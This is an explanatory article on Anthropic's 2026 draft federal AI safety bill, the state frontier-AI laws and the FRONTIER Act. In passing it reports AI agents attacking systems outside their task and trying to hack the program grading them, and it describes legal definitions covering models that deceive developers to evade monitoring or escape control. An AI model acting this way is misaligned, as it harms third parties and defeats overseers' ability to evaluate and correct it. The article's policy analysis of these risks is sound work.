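# Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill and its promised revision (2026)

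## US law on dangerous AI models before the draft

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, drafted a federal AI safety bill and circulated it to a few offices in Congress. Politico published the text on October 16. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House of Representatives. By October 19 Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had said the company would revise part of the draft, according to Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, in the AI policy publication Transformer.

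Much of the dispute over the draft was about which existing law it would displace. By autumn 2026, Congress had passed no law specifically on the dangers of the most capable AI models, but California, New York and Illinois had each passed one. Federal officials and the courts could also use some older, general powers against an AI model, and federal officials had used one of them in June.

### Which models, and which harms

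A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models of its time. All three states define the term by the computing power used in training, and they set the same threshold. Under the California law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Later rounds of training that adjust an existing model count toward the total. Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

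Computing power is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the California bill and accepted its computing threshold as a starting point, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, though it can only recommend changes.

The harms in view are large ones. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

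- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time would fall outside it.

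A second definition, "critical safety incident", sets out what companies must report. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control of a model if this causes death or injury. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, also counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

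### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. This led to SB 53, a less strict bill, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch", with transparency as its main instrument.

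Each large developer writes its own safety rules, and the state enforces them. The company must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it weighs them before a release, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law leaves these choices to the company. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. A company that breaks its own framework, misses a report or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a fine.

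A weakness of SB 53 is that a company can comply by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis by a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, cites the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with a cursory framework written in general terms.

New York's RAISE Act started out tougher. Its first version prohibited companies from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts that version's fines at up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but negotiated a rewrite with lawmakers, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*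 (2026) shows how much of the final wording follows California's.

Some differences from California's law remained. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay the costs of a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can add rules, including reporting requirements, without new legislation. It was barely staffed in autumn 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, along with Hochul's remark that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". On November 17 the state's attorney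 general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois added a check on whether companies follow their published commitments. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must report any material departure from the law's framework and transparency requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither the company nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may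 not depend on the result.

Those rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. Bullock doubts that they are enough, because the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The act gives Illinois no explicit power to write detailed auditing standards that might prevent this.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
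| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
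| Largest fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois fines come from the version of the bill that the state Senate passed, as published by the Illinois General Assembly. In each state, only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines. They are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large.

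None of the three laws lets an official keep a model off the market because it is too dangerous. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge it. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but that is a filing requirement, with a fine of $1,000 a day for ignoring it.

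### Preemption, and the fight over a single national rule

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. For example, a federal statute bars states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of certain pork on animal-welfare grounds, a rule that formally applied to sellers. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which Bullock discusses, the Supreme Court still struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If states could avoid the federal statute by regulating sales instead of slaughter, the statute would have little effect.

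A federal standard displaces more state law if Congress makes it a ceiling than if it makes it a floor, which lets states set stricter rules. For example, if Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, a floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline, while a ceiling would give companies 15 days everywhere. California's SB 53 similarly overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it expressly gives way to federal preemption.

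Companies want a ceiling mainly because they sell the same model in every state, and each new state law can bring its own deadlines, filings and definitions. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork". Anthropic had also said it preferred a federal rule. The complaint is weaker for the frontier laws alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes substantially harmonized and, together, a de facto national standard. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states. The argument is stronger for AI law in general, where Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state laws in 2025 and nearly 1,000 more pending.

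Safety advocates worry more about blocking future state laws than about losing the current ones. States have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and Bullock argues that the three acts were meant as a foundation for stronger ones. A federal ceiling on AI rules written in 2026 could stay in place for years while the models it governs change greatly. Hashim makes the same point about Anthropic's draft, arguing that without the state laws, only Congress could pass stricter rules.

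Bullock thinks no state agency can match the federal government's capacity to write and enforce technical rules, so the states cannot regulate dangerous AI models alone. He considers it reasonable to trade the three state laws for a strong federal equivalent, but he objects to preempting much more state law than the federal rules would replace.

In 2025 Congress came close to preempting state AI laws and replacing them with what Bullock describes as "essentially nothing". The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Supporters of the moratorium included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the investor Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey of the defense company Anduril, according to Bellan (2025), *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill*. A Senate version tied the moratorium to $500 million in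 new broadband funding.

Members of both parties opposed the freeze. Republican opponents argued that it would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then withdrew, objecting that no federal protections were in place to replace state laws, Government Technology reported. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

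The White House then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In late 2025 it issued an executive order that relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York enacted the RAISE Act despite the order.

### Powers that could already stop a model

In June 2026 the federal government showed that it could remove a model from public use without an AI statute. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the sensitive technology foreigners may obtain, to bar foreign nationals from accessing a related model, Fable 5. The order didn't formally bar Americans, but Bullock writes that in practice it required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Anthropic's notice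 described a directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Export controls can be drastic and fast, but they are a poor fit for frontier AI. Congress did not design them for it, their legal basis in this case was open to question, and Bullock notes that the company got no due process. A ban on foreign access also might not cover a model that only American staff used inside the company, although the state laws treat internal use as a source of catastrophic risk in its own right.

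The national security agencies had a narrower role. Another White House order called for a program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models for offensive cyber capabilities before release. Senior officials had also talked about mandatory licensing, similar to drug approval, but the program was voluntary. The government could learn through it that a model was dangerous, but the program alone could not stop a company from releasing the model.

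State courts are the least tested route. A judge can issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, if a plaintiff or a state official has a valid legal claim and shows that the harm justifies the order. That power comes from general law, and each of the three state acts provides that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, argued that Anthropic's draft would probably make such orders harder to get than they already were. It is uncertain how readily a judge would halt a frontier model before it had caused any harm, because the claim would rest on a forecast and on law written with other products in mind.

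### Discussion drafts and bills

Anthropic's text was a discussion draft, a proposal written in legislative language and circulated to get reactions. It has no bill number, has not been referred to a committee, and cannot be voted on. Only a member of Congress, not a company, can introduce a bill. Once introduced, a bill binds no one until both chambers pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

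Members of Congress also use discussion drafts. The FRONTIER Act began as one in June 2026, and its sponsors introduced the bill in July. Bullock, writing about the June text, observed that a discussion draft is meant to expose problems while its drafters can still fix them.

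## What Anthropic asked of lawmakers from 2024 to September 2026

Anthropic had taken public positions on AI bills for more than two years before Politico published the company's draft, and critics compared the draft with those positions. According to Hashim, the company had long argued that leading in AI would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to push for policies adequate to catastrophic risks. Anthropic asked for stricter regulation over time. In 2024 it asked California to drop most of the enforcement from a safety bill, but by June 2026 it wanted Congress to let the government keep a dangerous model off the market.

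### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause one. The state could have sued a company whose plan fell short, even if no one had been harmed. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on what a plan should contain.

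On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if lawmakers made all the changes it proposed. The central change was to replace "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Companies would still have to publish a plan, but each would decide its contents. Before a disaster, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or carry out its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a disaster occurred, a court would consider the plan's quality in deciding whether the company was liable, even if someone else had misused the model.

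The company explained this liability rule by contrasting AI models with laptops. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, no court blames the manufacturer, who could not have prevented it. Developers can train an AI model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view they have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. Anthropic argued against detailed rules based on its experience with its own voluntary safety policy, which was less than a year old. It had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch, and it saw a substantial risk that state agencies would be wrong about which precautions work.

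It also wanted lawmakers to abolish the Frontier Model Division, take contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

Liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest disasters. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is no greater for a catastrophe that costs a hundred times its value than for one that costs just enough to bankrupt it. Damages also come only after the harm, which is too late if no one can undo it.

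Wiener accepted some of the changes. The most important one limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amended bill also dropped the Frontier Model Division. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). One remaining worry was that the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, which Amodei called "a vector for overreach". He also warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away.

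The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic's intervention helped or hurt. Amodei gave his account in a post on X in December 2026. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes a full translation of the post. He wrote that Anthropic had quickly concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, and that the large companies detested it. Anthropic had about 500 staff and was not yet one of the large companies.

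Amodei recalled spending hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He sketched alternative versions, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to soften the other companies' opposition and, he thinks, almost succeeded, but they decided even the amended bill was too strict. He also phoned the governor to repeat the company's position. He thinks safety advocates misread the politics, and that by pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a social media fight between camps, they unintentionally strengthened the coalition against regulation that dominated the next two years.

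The blog Astral Codex Ten published a different account, based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. It describes the bill as light-touch and says Californians favored it by 62 to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. It attributes the veto to wealthy investors with influence over Newsom, in particular his donor Ron Conway, and says Anthropic "dithered" before publicly supporting the bill.

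The bill was vetoed despite the concessions, which is consistent with Amodei's forecast, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Political realism explains only part of what Anthropic did. In its July letter, Anthropic objected to pre-harm enforcement on its merits, and in June 2026 Amodei wrote that he had had "mixed feelings" about the bill because laws written too early tend to miss the real risks.

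### The 2025 freeze, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 Anthropic opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress was considering. Amodei argued against it in The New York Times on June 5, as Edwards reported in *In 10 years, all bets are off* (2025). He called the freeze "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*) and warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He asked instead for a federal rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, their precautions and their criteria for release, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He objected to displacing state laws with nothing to replace them, which is a narrower position than opposing all preemption.

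That September, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, KQED reported. Much like the first half of the company's 2024 proposal, the bill has developers write their own safety plans and the state hold them to what they publish. Anthropic's summary of the bill included nothing like the other half, the liability rule. The company also wanted a better way of deciding which models to cover, more detail from developers about their tests and precautions, and a power for regulators to update the rules.

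SB 53 had also become weaker in the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed changes that cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, as Anthropic had wanted for SB 1047. Amodei later denied that Anthropic had sought a weak law. He wrote that Anthropic had earlier supplied a stronger draft, and that the bill's authors compromised to keep at least one other large company neutral.

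Anthropic was cooler toward New York's RAISE Act. After the legislature passed the first version in 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on social media that key definitions were too broad, and that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short and would produce needless reports. He also warned that minor technical violations could bring fines of millions of dollars, a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, called the warning about fines scaremongering. He replied that the bill covered only companies that spent over $100 million on computing for their final training runs, and that courts generally reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Financial companies in the state already had the same 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents.

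By June 2026 Amodei counted RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped pass. New York had by then adopted the milder final version, which kept the 72-hour deadline. Amodei has also cited the revenue thresholds in RAISE and SB 53 as a way to spare smaller companies. Startups dispute how much this helps them, according to a commentary in Lawfare.

In 2026 the company backed stricter state bills. Amodei wrote in his December post that SB 53 had made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he claimed a key role for Anthropic in the Illinois law that requires yearly audits. The Illinois legislature passed that law in May. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, which covered the law's passage, also reported that investors had valued Anthropic at $900 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time. If Amodei was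 right in 2024 that a bill needs at least one large AI company not to oppose it, Anthropic could now be that company.

### The June 2026 proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for binding federal regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why the company had previously asked for little more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could easily have focused on the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work. Mythos Preview, the model that had upended cybersecurity that spring, convinced him that the risks were now concrete enough to regulate.

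He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Developers would have to submit frontier models to technical testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He left room for stricter measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes.

Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its Advanced AI Framework, published alongside the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the developers covered.

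**Testing and disclosure.** Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Every six months they would publish a report on the overall risk from their models, including any substantially riskier ones they used only internally. The public version would have to include enough of the reasoning for an outsider to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one was hurt, which is stricter than the state laws. They would have 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had asked in 2024. California's deadline is the same, but New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours.

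**Auditing.** Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. Evaluators would see unredacted reports, test the most capable models, question the company and publish their own assessment of the risk. They could generally publish what they liked, including concerns about the company's conduct, subject to confidentiality rules protecting trade secrets and national security.

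Anthropic acknowledged that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, it suggested that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to companies at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund. Either measure would weaken the tie between company and auditor that Bullock criticized in the Illinois law, although in the framework Anthropic only recommended exploring them.

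The framework would require developers to protect model weights, training systems and internal development from outsiders and their own staff. Developers would have to hire or assign people to try to break in, then tell the government what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had been fixed. The framework also calls for channels to report "distillation" attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy.

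The framework is least definite about the power to "block or deter" unsafe models. Anthropic listed only "possible approaches" and suggested that lawmakers could start with a lighter version. It firmly recommended fines that grow with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, and protection for employees and contractors who report dangers.

Under the approach it described, an agency could act in four situations:

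- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic listed several optional limits on this power. One would make the agency go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders or a fast-tracked case if catastrophe was imminent. Another would make the agency rely on the developer's or evaluator's findings about the risk, not its own judgment. If Congress adopted both, a regulator convinced that a model was dangerous could not act as long as the paperwork was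 in order and neither the developer nor the evaluator agreed.

Even so, the proposal went further than OpenAI's proposal from eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Since 2024, Anthropic had reversed its position on contractors and come to accept a regulator that could act on evidence of danger before any harm occurred.

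**Preemption.** Anthropic wrote that Congress should displace state laws only if it enacted a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law should replace state law only for the functions Congress had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators. It also wrote that courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states, and that complying with the federal rules should not make a company immune from state lawsuits.

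These conditions are demanding, and they provide the clearest standard for judging the October draft. Because the framework leaves the blocking power so open, people can disagree about which federal law would be strong enough, though "the strongest measures" suggests the stricter of the available options.

A second part of the framework recommended public spending on defenses against biological and cyber attacks, including screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling respirators.

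### The Pentagon and the export-control order

While Anthropic was asking Congress to give the government more power over AI models, it was fighting two uses of executive power against the company. The Next Web reported that when the framework appeared, Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a "supply chain risk". Amodei later wrote that some parts of the government had been hostile to Anthropic partly because of its work for AI regulation.

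The other dispute was over the export-control order of June 12, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter covered even the company's foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had apparently learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the jailbreak to a report by Amazon researchers.

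Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

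The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order lasted less than three weeks. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reported that Mythos 5 returned first, for a group of US organizations with separate government approval. The administration lifted the controls on June 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned to users worldwide.

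The order gave Anthropic a practical reason to want limits on any official who could block a model. But the company had called for a fair statutory process before the order, so the order cannot be the only source of the limits in the October draft.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went beyond the June proposals. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not call for a halt to training.

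Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

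He dismissed earlier calls for a pause, dating back to 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought researchers could learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, though some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian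 ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf himself accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought the proposals all suited Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires those supervisors, while an evaluator whom the company invites in may hope for a much better-paid job there. He thought the arrangement was closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

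That objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but weaker against the legal requirement Amodei also wanted, although a law would still have to settle who chose and paid the evaluators. The October draft did not try to turn the plan into law. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino described the draft as a translation of the Advanced AI Framework into legislative language. He wrote that the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working on "if or how" they could become policy.

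## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

In July, before Anthropic circulated its draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) would replace the three state laws on frontier models with federal rules that are stricter on most points. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency, which none of the state laws allows.

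### From GAAIA to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte wanted one national rule and had supported the 2025 freeze on state AI laws. Bullock writes that Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would back an AI bill with preemption. Trahan had favored more oversight of AI, and she wrote that Mythos's cyberattack abilities led her to support the bill. To reach a deal, Obernolte accepted binding duties on AI companies and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

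On June 4, 2026, they and four other House members, two from each party, released the result as a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with four titles, covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The Illinois legislature had just passed its audit law, and IAPP's *A View from DC* suggests that the two events were connected. GAAIA adopted the Illinois idea of outside audits and went further, with specialized, licensed auditors reporting twice a year.

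The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some in the industry objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

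Bullock's analysis for LawAI was more favorable to the federal rules than most of these reactions, but he still concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written. He liked its broad rulemaking power. An agency cannot build technical expertise in days or months, he argued, so Congress should start before a crisis forces it to regulate. He found three main faults:

- Auditors could judge a company's precautions inadequate, but it was unclear what would follow. The government could fine a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. A company that did both properly might be free to ignore the auditor's advice.
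- The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law. State law already protects those reports, and a dangerous AI project may be entirely legal.
- For three years, the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

Bullock thought the third fault was by far the most serious. Courts would probably judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording, as the Supreme Court did in the slaughterhouse case. A Texas ban on developing AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted. An Idaho law on chatbots and child safety might be too, if operators could comply only by changing how they trained their models. The draft included no federal child safety rules to replace these laws.

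The sponsors revised the text over seven weeks and introduced the new version on July 23. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, describes it as an update of the parts of GAAIA that concern the Commerce Department, with narrower preemption and sharper rules on auditing and reporting.

| | GAAIA (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier AI, workforce, cybersecurity, research | Frontier AI |
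| Office in charge | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no budget set |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" AI development | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

The emergency power also appears to be new, since Bullock did not list one among the main catastrophic-risk provisions of GAAIA.

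Commentators disagree about how much the bill lost by dropping GAAIA's whistleblower section. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, calls the section the best-thought-out part of GAAIA because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign their rights away. Bullock had thought it nearly redundant. The new bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident to the government in confidence, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee for making the report.

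### Who is covered, and what companies must disclose

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
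| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed evaluator for ongoing assessment |

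The state laws use only a revenue threshold, set at $500 million a year. The federal test would cover a company that spends heavily on research before it has much to sell, but not one with high revenue and a modest AI budget. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said in the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that tying coverage to AI investment would spare startups.

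The safety framework resembles the one California requires. The company would still choose its own risk thresholds, meaning the levels of capability or danger at which it will act. Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which could rule out cursory ones like xAI's.

Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. This requirement closely follows the Illinois model, and the auditor would not need a license.

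A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. These deadlines match New York's and Illinois's, but the bill covers more incidents than the state laws do. If someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the developer would have to report it even if no one is hurt.

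Large developers would send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Some of the most capable models may never go on sale, or may be used inside a company for months before they do.

### Licensed evaluators

The yearly audit would check whether a company kept its promises. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization to assess whether their precautions are good enough. These organizations are a type of independent evaluator that would need a license from the new under secretary.

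To get a license, an evaluator must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will prescribe and check fixes, and how it will keep up with the technology. To grant the license, the under secretary must find that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to write detailed rules on conflicts of interest, funding and the minimum content of an assessment.

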